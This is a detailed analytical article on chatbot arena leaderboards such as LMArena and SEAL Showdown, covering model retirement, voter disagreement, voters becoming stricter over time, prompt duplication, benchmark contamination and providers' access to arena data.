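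Ties increase the number of battles a developer needs. If 44% of the votes are ties, it takes about 460 battles to get 260 decisive votes. Small improvements take many more votes to detect. A developer needs about 2,400 decisive votes to distinguish a version that wins 52% of the time from one that is no better than its predecessor.

Arena may not provide that many battles between two given models, because its pool is large. The policy LMArena published in May 2025 also allowed it to hide the opponent's name in the battle data it gave to providers. If it did, a provider couldn't pick out the battles against its own older model. A company with an important decision should probably run the direct comparison itself.

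### Models that stop appearing

One reason for retiring a model under Arena's policy is that the same series has a newer one. Once Arena retires the older model, users can no longer vote between the two directly, so any later comparison must go through opponents that both have faced.

Singh and colleagues checked how many of the 243 public models in their data were still active in spring 2025. Between 3 March and 23 April, 205 of them (84%) averaged 10 or fewer battles. The platform's public code listed only 47 models as retired.

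At least nine of the 205 inactive models must also be among the 47 on the official list, because the two groups add up to 252 and there are only 243 models in total. Singh and colleagues therefore can't be quite right to describe all 205 as silently retired. Even so, at least 158 models had almost stopped appearing without an official notice.

Including official retirements, 80% of proprietary models had become inactive, compared with 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. A proprietary model was therefore nearly twice as likely as a fully open-source one to remain in regular battles.

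This gap does not prove that the organizers favored proprietary models. The highest-scoring models got extra battles, and many of these models were proprietary. Singh and colleagues point out that because daily votes are limited, extra battles for new models and private variants can leave older models with almost none. An older model in this position is affected in much the same way as one that was deliberately retired.

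### A simulation with four models

A retired model's score depends on the prompts people used while it was active, and those prompts change over time. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model unusually good at Russian would have gained from this rise only if it was still in battles.

To show how retiring models can affect a ranking, Singh and colleagues invented four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. They set each model's chance of beating each of the others on each task. For example, model B beats D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second.

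The simulation has 2,000 battles. The first 1,000 are mostly on the first task, and the rest shift towards the second. In one scenario all four models remain throughout, while in the other model D is retired halfway.

The table below shows a simplified calculation from the same win rates. It uses only the first task in the first half and only the second task in the second half, ignores random variation, and counts a tie as half a win.

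| Model | Average wins, task 1 | Average wins, task 2 | Place if D stays | Place if D retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 72% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 53% | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| D | 27% | 63% | 3 | 4 |

All four models change rank. B benefits because it keeps its early wins against D and avoids the later battles, most of which it would have lost. A is at a disadvantage because it beats D more often on the second task than on the first. D's score comes entirely from the task it is bad at. Singh and colleagues report the same pattern in their full simulation, where retirement lowers A and D and raises B and C.

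The simulation shows that retiring one model can change the order of the models that remain. It doesn't show how often this happens on Arena, because Singh and colleagues chose the win rates rather than measuring them. A change in prompts is unlikely to take a real model from losing 90% of its battles against an opponent to winning 80% of them. The simulation also removes one model out of four, which affects a ranking far more than removing one out of several hundred.

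A calculation with the Russian prompts gives a more realistic estimate of the effect's size. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on Russian prompts and 50% on all others, against opponents of average strength. If the share of Russian prompts rises from 1% to 15.7%, its overall win rate rises from 50.1% to 51.6%, a gain of about 10 points. If the model had been retired before the change, its score would be about 10 points too low for the newer mix of prompts. Near the top of the table, that could move it several places.

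Singh and colleagues take the true ranking to be the one in which D stays, but that ranking gives equal weight to old and new tasks. On the second task alone, the order is A, D, B, C. If Arena gave old and new votes equal weight, its ranking would not fully reflect what people ask today, even if it never retired a model.

A second simulation, with seven models, tested what happens when battles connect too few pairs of models. With battles between all pairs, the fitted ranking matched the models' true strengths. With battles between only some pairs, the ranking put the four weakest models in the wrong order. The researchers showed that heavy retirement could leave Arena's real battles this poorly connected, but not that this had happened.

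### How Arena now handles retired models

In its reply to the study, LMArena promised to mark retired models but did not address the count of 205 or the simulations.

The May 2025 policy introduced a public list of all models retired from battles, starting on 15 June. It also allowed LMArena to retire a model with at least 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" better models from more than three providers at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues had criticized this rule because it was unclear whether one condition was enough, or what counted as the same series.

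Arena's current policy keeps the public list but drops the numerical thresholds. Arena now reserves the right to retire models and gives examples of reasons, such as a model no longer being publicly accessible. Outsiders can check which models it has retired more easily than they can check whether it applied a consistent rule. Singh and colleagues had proposed retiring the lowest-scoring 30% separately among proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, but Arena did not adopt that rule.

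Retired models still influence the scores of active ones. Arena explained in August 2025 that battles against models it has removed from the table help estimate the strength of those still in it. It now includes those battles in its published vote totals.

In July 2025, Arena improved its reweighting of rarely drawn pairs, partly because it can't collect new votes on retired models. According to Arena's current policy, this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often it samples each model.

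That claim is too strong for retired models. Reweighting can make old battles count for more, but it can't show how a retired model would have done on newer prompts. In the simplified four-model example, giving every pair equal weight still leaves the order at B, A, C, D. To correct the order, Arena would need new battles with the retired model, like those LMSYS collected in 2023 when it brought back the March version of GPT-4. Arena can collect them only while someone still hosts the model.

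## Voters who disagree and voters who grow stricter

Even if Arena brought back a retired model, different people would judge it, and returning voters might judge it more strictly than before. The Bradley-Terry regression does not account for this, because it gives each model one score for all voters.

### A minority that the ranking cannot show

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with six models, A to F. Sixty percent of voters rank them in alphabetical order and the other 40% in reverse. A wins 60% of its battles against every other model, and the overall ranking runs from A to F. A user who tries the top three will find their favourite if they belong to the majority, but will miss it if they belong to the minority, whose favourite, F, is ranked last.

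The researchers then construct a second group of voters with the same win rates for every pair, and so the same ranking, but in which everyone's favourite is one of the top three models, A, B or C. A platform needs several votes from each person to tell the two groups apart, because only these show whether the people who prefer F to A are the same people who prefer F to B.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of the top k models fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first group, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all of the top three, so the list fails.

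They applied the test to the top 20 models in LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations, using simulated voters whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 prompt categories. When the voters stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry order failed at the top four and the top five. With more varied voters it failed only at the top five, and with the most varied it always passed, because no large group of voters wanted the same excluded model. Real people ask about more than one kind of thing, so the simulation shows only that Arena's ranking could fail the test.

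An alternative ranking passed in every simulation. It fills each place with a model for the voters whom the higher-placed models serve badly. But it requires the platform to choose pairs for each voter and to collect more votes per person as the list grows. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that Arena's data from January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

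With so few votes per person, a platform also can't measure how strongly people prefer a model. Suppose 60% of people would choose A over B in 88% of their votes, and the other 40% would choose B in 98% of theirs. If everyone votes once, A wins 54% of the battles. But on the log-odds scale the first group leans towards A by 2 and the second leans towards B by 4, so the average preference favours B by 0.4.

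To rank models by average preference, a platform would have to ask the same person about the same pair of models and the same task repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows slowly as the gap between the models shrinks, with the logarithm of one over the gap. Whether a strong preference should outweigh a mild one is a matter of values, and Arena's method does not measure how strong a preference is.

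### Separate rankings for 115 users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for individual Arena users to see how far real voters disagree. They used the 115 users who had voted in at least 25 battles, out of 13,383 in an early public release. They calculated Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry scores from each user's votes alone, then measured the rank correlation between that user's ranking and the overall one, leaving out models the user had never judged.

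| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 43% | 10% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for choosing a model, but much of the spread could be noise. The average user wrote 59 different prompts, and each battle compared two of the 20 models, so a typical user judged each model about six times. Six evenly split battles leave a standard error of about 140 points on Arena's scale, even before allowing for uncertainty in the opponents' ratings.

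If the models' true scores also had a standard deviation of 140 points and all 115 users had identical tastes, the correlation between one user's estimated scores and the true ones would average only about 1/√2, or 0.71. For a user with 25 votes, it would be about 0.54. The observed Elo average of 0.43 is lower, and real disagreement may explain part of the gap, but ties and the dependence of Elo ratings on vote order would also lower the correlation. The study does not include a simulation of 115 voters with identical tastes, each casting as many votes as a real user, which would give a proper baseline.

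The Bradley-Terry result is harder to believe. The researchers suggest that this method picks up individual taste, while Elo smooths each person's ratings towards the aggregate. But each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so any agreement with the overall ranking must come from those votes. The same votes can't contain a clear shared order under one method and almost none under the other. The low Bradley-Terry figure probably reflects the difficulty of fitting 20 scores to a few dozen votes. For example, a model that won both of its battles has an infinite best-fitting score.

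The study also looked at what the 115 people asked about and how they wrote. One program described each user's prompts as a mixture of ten topics, and another scored them on 768 features of style, such as formality. One user wrote mostly about history and government, while others covered many topics. The writing styles fell into three groups: formal and well punctuated, fragmentary, and in between.

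Neural networks trained on 97 of the users then predicted the other 18 users' ratings from those users' topics and style. The error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry scores than it would have been from predicting the average ratings for everyone. This suggests that people who ask about similar things in a similar way also prefer similar models. But the researchers chose each network's design by its error on those same 18 users, so part of the improvement may be luck. The result also doesn't show which styles go with a preference for which models.

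If the low correlations come mostly from noise, the overall ranking is still a better guide for a person choosing a model than their own few dozen votes. If the correlations are low mostly because tastes differ, the person should collect more votes of their own and rely on those.

### Rankings by language

Pooling the votes of similar people gives larger samples. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided about 89,000 votes from the 2025 release into groups and fitted a separate ranking to each. Scores spread out much further when they grouped votes by the language of the prompt than when they grouped them by task, by hour or at random. Grok-4, which ranked in the top five overall, came last of 52 models on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

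Part of this may be due to a model being bad at Arabic rather than to voters' taste. Either way, an Arabic speaker should look at the Arabic ranking, if it has enough votes.

Two other figures from the study are weaker evidence of disagreement. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposing vote on the same pair of models. A 64 to 36 split produces that figure, and identical voters would split that way between two models of fairly similar strength. They also find that five rankings together cover 96% of votes, compared with 21% for a single ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicted it well, so two opposite rankings with widely spaced scores would cover almost every vote, even if people had voted at random.

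### SEAL Showdown's voters

In September 2025, Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown, an arena with a different pool of voters. Its voters are contributors to Scale's Outlier platform, who get free use of leading models in a chat app. The app occasionally offers a comparison in the middle of an ordinary conversation. The user can decline before seeing either answer, or can view both and choose one of them, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning answer. Voting is unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

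Scale verifies its users and allows one account per person, so it can break down the results by age, country and profession. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about a third of users are in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Their median age is 31, and 89% have attended or are attending college. People with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of the votes. The launch post, *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), contrasts these voters with the hobbyists on other platforms, but they are not a representative sample of the public either.

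Gu's post lists the winners by region and age:

| Group | First place |
|---|---|
| Europe | ChatGPT |
| Africa and Oceania | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tied |
| Other continents | ChatGPT and Claude tied |
| Age 18–30 | ChatGPT and Claude tied |
| Age 30–50 | ChatGPT |
| Over 50 | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tied |

The three-way ties are in small groups, so they may reflect sample size rather than different preferences. Showdown ties models whose score ranges overlap, and smaller groups have wider ranges. Oceania has 2.1% of the users. If it also has 2.1% of the battles, its ranges are about seven times as wide as the overall ones, or roughly ±55 points instead of ±8. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 53 points behind GPT-5 Chat in the launch ranking, so the two would tie in Oceania even if people there voted like everyone else. Much the same applies to users 55 or over, who make up only 7% of the total.

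Age may still matter. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard from Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies, found that age divided users more than any other demographic factor it included.

Scale has better evidence on profession. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took users' job titles from their résumés and found that a regression predicted votes better when it included profession, even after they controlled for the topic of the prompt. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (a likelihood ratio of 305 with 209 extra parameters). In coding battles, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did.

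A voter's profession can shift the scores of a few models, but it does little to help predict an individual vote. When the test used all 108,176 battles in the data, including profession lowered the average prediction penalty by about 0.0014; a coin-toss forecast has a penalty of 0.69.

The disagreement between whole platforms can be far larger. In October 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort ranked second on Arena. On Showdown, it tied for last among 22 models, according to Scale AI's later post *SEAL Showdown*. It ranked lower there at higher reasoning effort, placing 14th at low effort and 19th at medium.

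Scale AI suspected that the setting explained GPT-5's losses, so it asked people to write prompts specifically for testing the model. In these 846 battles, GPT-5 still lost most of its decisive votes against 11 of 12 opponents. Showdown's voters may have different preferences from Arena's, but they may also be seeing different answers. Showdown displays raw output from each model's API, and Scale AI had noticed that the output of two earlier OpenAI reasoning models often lacked markdown formatting. Some reasoning models do rank highly on Showdown. In a 2026 table from Scale Labs, the company's research site, Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking tied for first place and GPT-5.5 at medium effort was third.

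Scale has a commercial interest in this comparison because its customers include developers who want to know how different groups judge their models. It promises never to give outsiders the votes behind the Showdown ranking, but its policy allows it to sell developers similar data once that data is 60 days old.

### Unchanged models, harsher verdicts

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but people may also have come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated the two explanations by following votes on models that did not change.

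They used Arena's public log from May 2023 to August 2024, which contains 1,260,967 votes on pairs of frozen models. A frozen model is either a dated version that a company promises not to change or an open model with fixed weights. They left out names such as "gemini-pro", which can refer to different versions over time. Their regression gives each of the 2,231 pairs its own starting level and estimates how votes on the same pair shift from month to month.

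The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The regression combines many pairs that were active at different times, so Chen and colleagues also looked at the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

In the 2024 data, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. These extra votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties hardly changed. Among the remaining decisive votes, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the data as at the beginning; its share of them changed by 0.00 points a month.

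The stronger model's share is flat on average, so opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out. It also wasn't flat for the whole period. In the first months of the log, when there were few votes and only a few early models, the share fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 onward, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level.

### Ruling out other causes

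A pair of frozen models could get harsher verdicts over time because people asked harder questions, because a company served a model differently, or because Arena changed its website. The researchers repeated the analysis under conditions that should weaken the trend if one of these were the cause.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
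| Controlling for language, code, math and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 |
| Easy one-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by the voter's month of arrival | 1.25 |

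A new system prompt or output limit would usually change how much a model writes, so answer length is a way to check whether the companies made such changes. Chen and colleagues checked the website by going through its public code, and found 56 changes to the voting page. The trend continued between these changes.

The analysis is weakest on prompts, because the log doesn't include their text. The recorded prompt features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. If unrecorded features are linked to the trend as strongly as the recorded ones, together they would have to explain 23% of the variation to account for the whole rise. That seems high for features like tags and topics, but the recorded features are crude, so harder prompts may well account for some of the rise. Comparing votes on identical prompts in both years would settle the question, but too few votes came from frequently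 repeated prompts to give a precise answer.

The last three rows of the table concern the voters. The same voters became harsher over time, even on the same pair of models, so the change was not only due to sceptics replacing early enthusiasts. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than people who had arrived earlier. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.

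Rising expectations could explain both findings, since people who arrived in 2024 had probably already used better chatbots elsewhere. A single impressive answer doesn't seem to make voters stricter, because those who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next battle. It's unclear from the data whether people demanded better answers or had become better at noticing flaws, and nobody recorded which other models they used.

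The models improved greatly over the same period. If the average model of August 2024 had met its May 2023 counterpart, its expected score would have been 78%. But voters were no easier to satisfy with the better models: they chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of battles when the log began and in 20.6% when it ended. The log ends in August 2024, so it provides no evidence on whether voters' standards have kept rising at that pace in the two years since.

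### Correcting for stricter voters

Of the 18 frozen models with the most data, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. Anyone tracking these models one at a time would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

Because the rise was widely shared, Chen and colleagues could correct for it. For each model, they measured the monthly change on frozen pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that from the model's own monthly change. Suppose "both are bad" votes in one model's battles rise from 15% to 22%, while the rate on the frozen pairs rises by 6 points over the same months. The corrected rise for that model is 1 point. Across the 18 models, this correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

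The correction works whatever the shared cause is, including harder prompts, but it needs frozen models that remain in battles, so a platform that retires its old models loses its reference points. Saved pairs of answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference, because the prompts would stay the same too. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking every voter which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They recommend publishing the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one, because a measure of current satisfaction should reflect any increase in what people need from a model.

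Choices between two answers are therefore safer to compare across years than verdicts on whether the answers are good enough. But stricter voters can still change Arena scores, because some ratings, including those Chen and colleagues calculated for their own study, count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose a stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and the share of votes that are decisive falls from 64% to 50% as voters become stricter. Under that rule, its expected score drops from 61% to 58% and its lead shrinks from about 75 points to 58, although neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins two-thirds of decisive votes.

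## How often arena prompts repeat or copy benchmarks

Arena's protection against contamination depends on how many of its prompts are really new, and two audits have tried to measure this.

Dunlap, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Many User Prompts are New?*, audited the prompts for Arena and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the prompts sent to one provider, Cohere, cut each month's total by 20% on average, and that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. These figures are not directly comparable because the audits counted different things.

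### Detecting a near-duplicate

A computer can find exact copies by comparing texts character by character. This misses pairs such as "How many r's are in strawberry?" and "Count the letter r in strawberry", so both audits also used text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists a and b are is their cosine similarity:

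similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The product a · b is the sum of each number in one list times the matching number in the other. The length of a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows, so it is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at a right angle.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example with invented values:

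| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| How many r's are in strawberry? | (4, 3) |
| Count the letter r in strawberry. | (3, 4) |
| How many letters are in strawberry? | (5, 0) |

Each list has a length of 5. The two questions about the letter r have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. "How many r's" and "How many letters" have a similarity of 20 / 25 = 0.8, although the correct answers are three and ten. A threshold of 0.95 would match only the two equivalent questions, while 0.7 would also match "How many r's" with "How many letters".

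Dunlap and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, which they chose by reading pairs of prompts and judging whether both asked the same thing. Singh and colleagues used 0.95. The thresholds are not quite comparable because the audits used embeddings from different companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and the same score can mean a closer match in one system than in the other. But Singh and colleagues' threshold was clearly strict, since including near matches raised the share only about five percentage points above that of exact copies alone.

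The measured share of duplicates can vary several-fold depending on how a duplicate is defined. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found 5.8% duplicates by exact matching and 31.3% by a fuzzy method that compares three-word sequences.

### What each audit counted

Dunlap and colleagues used 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. For each prompt, they found the most similar prompt from any earlier day and called the new one fresh if the similarity was below 0.7. The share of fresh prompts was 100% at the start, when there were no earlier prompts to compare with, and settled between 70% and 80%.

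They expect it to stay in that range, but that forecast is based on eight months of data. The stock of old prompts keeps growing, so a new prompt becomes more likely to resemble one of them unless people keep finding new things to ask.

Singh and colleagues worked with 197,217 one-message conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. They left out February because they had too little data for that month.

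| Month | Exact copies within the month | Similarity above 0.95 within the month | Exact copies of a November prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 20.8% | 25.0% | – |
| December 2024 | 20.1% | 24.6% | 7.3% |
| January 2025 | 16.7% | 23.0% | 5.9% |
| March 2025 | 26.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| April 2025 | 16.6% | 20.8% | 3.7% |

About a fifth of prompts had an exact copy in the same month, but far fewer had one in an earlier month.

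Of the prompts from January 2025, 6.9% had appeared word for word in December, and 8.8% had a close match there. These figures matter to a developer who trains on one month's prompts, because they measure how many of the next month's prompts repeat them. The 7.3% that Singh and colleagues highlight is the share of December prompts that recurred in January.

### Why the figures differ

Arena's figure of 75% fresh prompts does not account for same-day repeats, because the audit compares each prompt only with prompts from earlier days. If someone types one riddle five times in an afternoon, all five copies can count as fresh. The monthly figures for Cohere include same-day repeats.

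Dunlap and colleagues also counted repeats within a day, but their figures contradict each other. They first write that 65% of prompts had appeared before, then that 65% were unique and that removing each user's same-day repeats raises this share to 80%.

The second statement fits the post's other numbers better. If 65 of 100 prompts are unique, the other 35 are repeats. The post attributes 60% of the repeats, or 21 prompts, to people repeating themselves. Removing those leaves 79 prompts, and the 65 unique ones make up 82% of them. If only 35 prompts were unique, the same steps would give 57%. So about 35% of prompts probably resembled an earlier one, counting earlier prompts from the same day.

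Cohere also saw only the prompts sent to its own models, so it missed a repeat if either copy went only to other companies' models. The rate of repeated prompts across the whole site may therefore be higher.

The duplicate rates could also be somewhat too high, because a battle between two Cohere models sends the company the same prompt twice, and Singh and colleagues may have counted these pairs as duplicates. The effect would be largest in March 2025, when Cohere was testing several private variants. With three variants in the arena, it received 19.4% of the prompts, up from 5.9% with one. At that level, battles between the variants would add three or four percentage points to the duplicate rate, which is nearly half of the difference between March and the other months.

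Given these differences, the audits are compatible. By Arena's looser standard, roughly a third of prompts resembled an earlier one, and a quarter resembled one from an earlier day. Only 5% to 8% matched a prompt from the previous month word for word. In its reply to the study, Arena disputed several other claims but not the duplication rates.

### What people type again and again

Variations of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the prompts in Arena's audit, or about 7,500 battles.

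Many other repeats occur when someone votes, then starts a new battle with the same prompt to see how two more models handle it. Dunlap and colleagues welcome this, because the same person then judges several pairs of models on the same question. But ten votes from one person on one riddle contain less information about the models than ten votes from different people on different prompts. If Arena's margins of error treat all votes as independent, they are a little too narrow.

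A third source is stock test questions, which people use because most models have got them wrong. Dunlap and colleagues give the examples of how many r's are in "strawberry" and whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. People ask such questions much more often when a new model comes out. The share of fresh prompts fell sharply in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and many of the most common prompts that week were versions of the strawberry question. Because new models get extra battles, these questions may strongly affect their early scores.

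Singh and colleagues suggest that puzzles like these are common because many Arena users are developers. They cite a count of one early release of 33,000 conversations, which contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

### Which repeats can reward memory

A repeated prompt gives a model an unfair advantage only if the model could have learned the answer beforehand. Most same-day repeats of a newly invented prompt therefore give no unfair advantage, because providers don't retrain their models within hours. A greeting has no correct answer to memorize, although a provider can still improve its model's reply.

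Stock questions carry the most risk, because they circulate for months and people discuss the answers online. A model could learn that "strawberry" has three r's without being able to count letters. It might then say that "blueberry", which has two, also has three. A voter who asked only about "strawberry" would not see that mistake.

Suppose a model wins 50% of battles on new prompts and 70% on prompts from its training data. If 7% of battles use prompts from its training data, it wins 51.4% overall, a gain of about 10 points on Arena's scale. If 25% do, it wins 55% and gains about 35 points. The 7% figure is probably more realistic for memorized answers, because the 25% includes prompts that merely resemble an earlier one, for which the old answer may be wrong.

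### What Arena removes before ranking

According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), the site removes duplicates among "overly frequent prompts (e.g., top 0.1%)" as a safeguard. Dunlap and colleagues confirm that this applies to the greetings. In a set of 250,000 different prompts, the top 0.1% would be the 250 most common. These would probably include the usual wording of the strawberry question, but not necessarily all its variants. If one person tries an unusual prompt on five pairs of models, all five votes are likely to stay in the data.

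The rule limits how much any one question can influence the ranking, but a model that has seen a question before can still win any remaining battle on it with a memorized answer.

In May 2024, LMSYS tested how repeated prompts affected Llama 3 70B's win rate. Using fuzzy string matching, which allows for small differences in wording, it found that about 9% of the prompts in the model's battles with five leading rivals were duplicates. Removing them changed the win rate by less than 0.6 percentage points against four of the rivals. Against the fifth, an older version of GPT-4, the rate rose by 1.4 points, but only 307 decisive votes remained for that pair, so the change means little.

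Repeated prompts therefore did not explain Llama 3's popularity. But the test could not detect memorized answers, because it kept one copy of each repeated prompt and every prompt that appeared only once.

### Benchmark questions in the arena

Dunlap and colleagues compared their prompts with popular benchmarks, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found matches for less than 1% of the prompts. This threshold is loose enough that it should catch many reworded questions as well as exact copies, which makes the result more convincing.

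A share this small can't change a model's overall score much. If a model won every battle on a benchmark question because it had memorized the answers, and won half of its other battles, its win rate would rise from 50% to at most 50.5%, a gain of three or four rating points.

The effect could be larger within a category. Math prompts made up 6.9% of the 2025 data described earlier. If all the benchmark matches were math problems, as many as one math prompt in seven could come from a benchmark.

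The comparison also covers only the benchmarks that Arena chose, and it catches only prompts whose embeddings are close to that of the original question. If someone translates a problem or puts it inside a long message, the similarity may fall below 0.7. Developers face the same difficulty when filtering paraphrased test questions out of their training data.

Dunlap and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks do not contaminate Arena's data, which is fair for overall scores. But a provider that runs its own model also receives every arena prompt the model answers. If the provider trains its next model on those prompts, the training data may include a question that another user types a month later, even if no benchmark has ever included it.

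### Since the audits

The data in both audits end by April 2025, and there appears to be no comparable audit of prompts from 2026. A new one would have to come from Arena or from a provider that receives a large share of the prompts. According to Singh and colleagues, the prompt collections that Arena publishes have had duplicates removed. This would explain why Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry on the July 2025 release, describes prompts as "almost never reused" across pairs of models. LMArena promised in 2025 to publish all the votes behind its public ranking, but only some of the prompts.

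The rate has probably changed since then. Since May 2026, Arena has counted battles from ordinary chats, which tend to have longer prompts. Two people are unlikely to write the same long prompt word for word, so exact repeats may now be rarer. But new models arrive very often. Arena added models to its text ranking on five days between 1 and 26 October 2026. If people still try the same stock questions on every new model, the surges that Dunlap and colleagues saw around individual launches may now be almost continuous.

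## What a developer gains by training on arena data

A provider that runs its own model can keep the arena prompts it receives and train on them. The developer of an open-weight model often receives no prompts, because another company runs the model.

### Who receives the prompts

Singh and colleagues explain that a developer in that position had to rely on Arena's public releases or ask for a sample of the battles involving its own models. In early 2025, Arena's policy limited the sample to 20% of those battles. The sample included the votes, which a developer can't learn from requests to its servers because people vote afterwards on Arena's site.

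Arena gave Cohere 43,729 complete battles from March 2024 to March 2025. The log of arena requests to Cohere's servers had 567,319 entries, thirteen times as many.

For other providers, the researchers used the battle counts on the public leaderboard to estimate the number of requests. Arena had collected about three million votes, and each battle sends the prompt to two models, which makes about six million requests. For each provider, the last column below shows the highest share of one day's battles that any single one of its models appeared in.

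| Provider | Estimated requests | Highest daily rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,240,000 | 34.0% |
| Google | 1,170,000 | 34.2% |
| Anthropic | 741,000 | 16.2% |
| Meta | 671,000 | 17.9% |
| Mistral | 370,000 | 11.3% |
| Alibaba | 325,000 | 15.3% |
| Cohere | 206,000 | 10.9% |
| xAI | 151,000 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek | 132,000 | 13.2% |
| Ai2 | 22,000 | 3.4% |

OpenAI received 20.4% of all requests and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models in the data together received 29.7%, and 41 models with permissive licenses, which the researchers class as fully open-source, received 8.9%.

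Singh and colleagues also describe these figures as shares of prompts, but a company sees a prompt if either of the two models answering it is its own. If Arena had paired models at random, OpenAI would have seen 1 − (1 − 0.204)², or about 37%, of the prompts.

The absolute numbers are probably too low as well. The estimate for Cohere is 206,000 requests, well under half the number in its log. The estimate counts only battles that ended in a vote on a public model, while the log probably also includes follow-up messages, private variants and prompts that nobody voted on.

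On the other hand, comparing two companies' share of requests with that of 83 open-weight models overstates the gap between proprietary and open-weight models. The average proprietary model received about 0.51% of the requests and the average open-weight model 0.36%. OpenAI and Google received so many partly because they had so many models in the arena.

LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The revised study's figures for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on how often open models appeared in battles. But many developers of open models never received the prompts from those battles.

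### More variants and more battles

A provider can raise its share of arena data by submitting more models. Cohere more than tripled its share by going from one private variant to three. Arena also affects the share through how often it shows each model, called the sampling rate.

On 31 January 2025, Singh and colleagues recorded 152 battles. Two private Google variants, code-named Enigma and Goblin, appeared in 52 and 36 of them. These two models alone gave Google the prompts from between 34% and 58% of the battles, depending on how often they were paired with each other.

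The highest daily rates come from small samples. OpenAI's 34.0% comes from one day on which GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Taking each provider's highest day also tends to select days when chance raised the rate. But chance can't explain a tenfold difference between Google and Ai2.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the user experience, whichever company made them, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. That reason doesn't apply to private variants, which had no public score and got extra battles because they were new. Even if LMArena showed every model equally often, a provider with ten models in the pool would receive far more prompts than a provider with one.

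### A million conversations anyone could use

Developers without this access could train on public data. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released one million conversations between about 210,000 users and 25 models, from April to August 2023. The data set includes ordinary chats with one model as well as arena battles, but no votes.

Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the small open model that the site offered by default. Zheng and colleagues considered the prompts highly valuable on their own, because a developer can have a better model write new answers to them.

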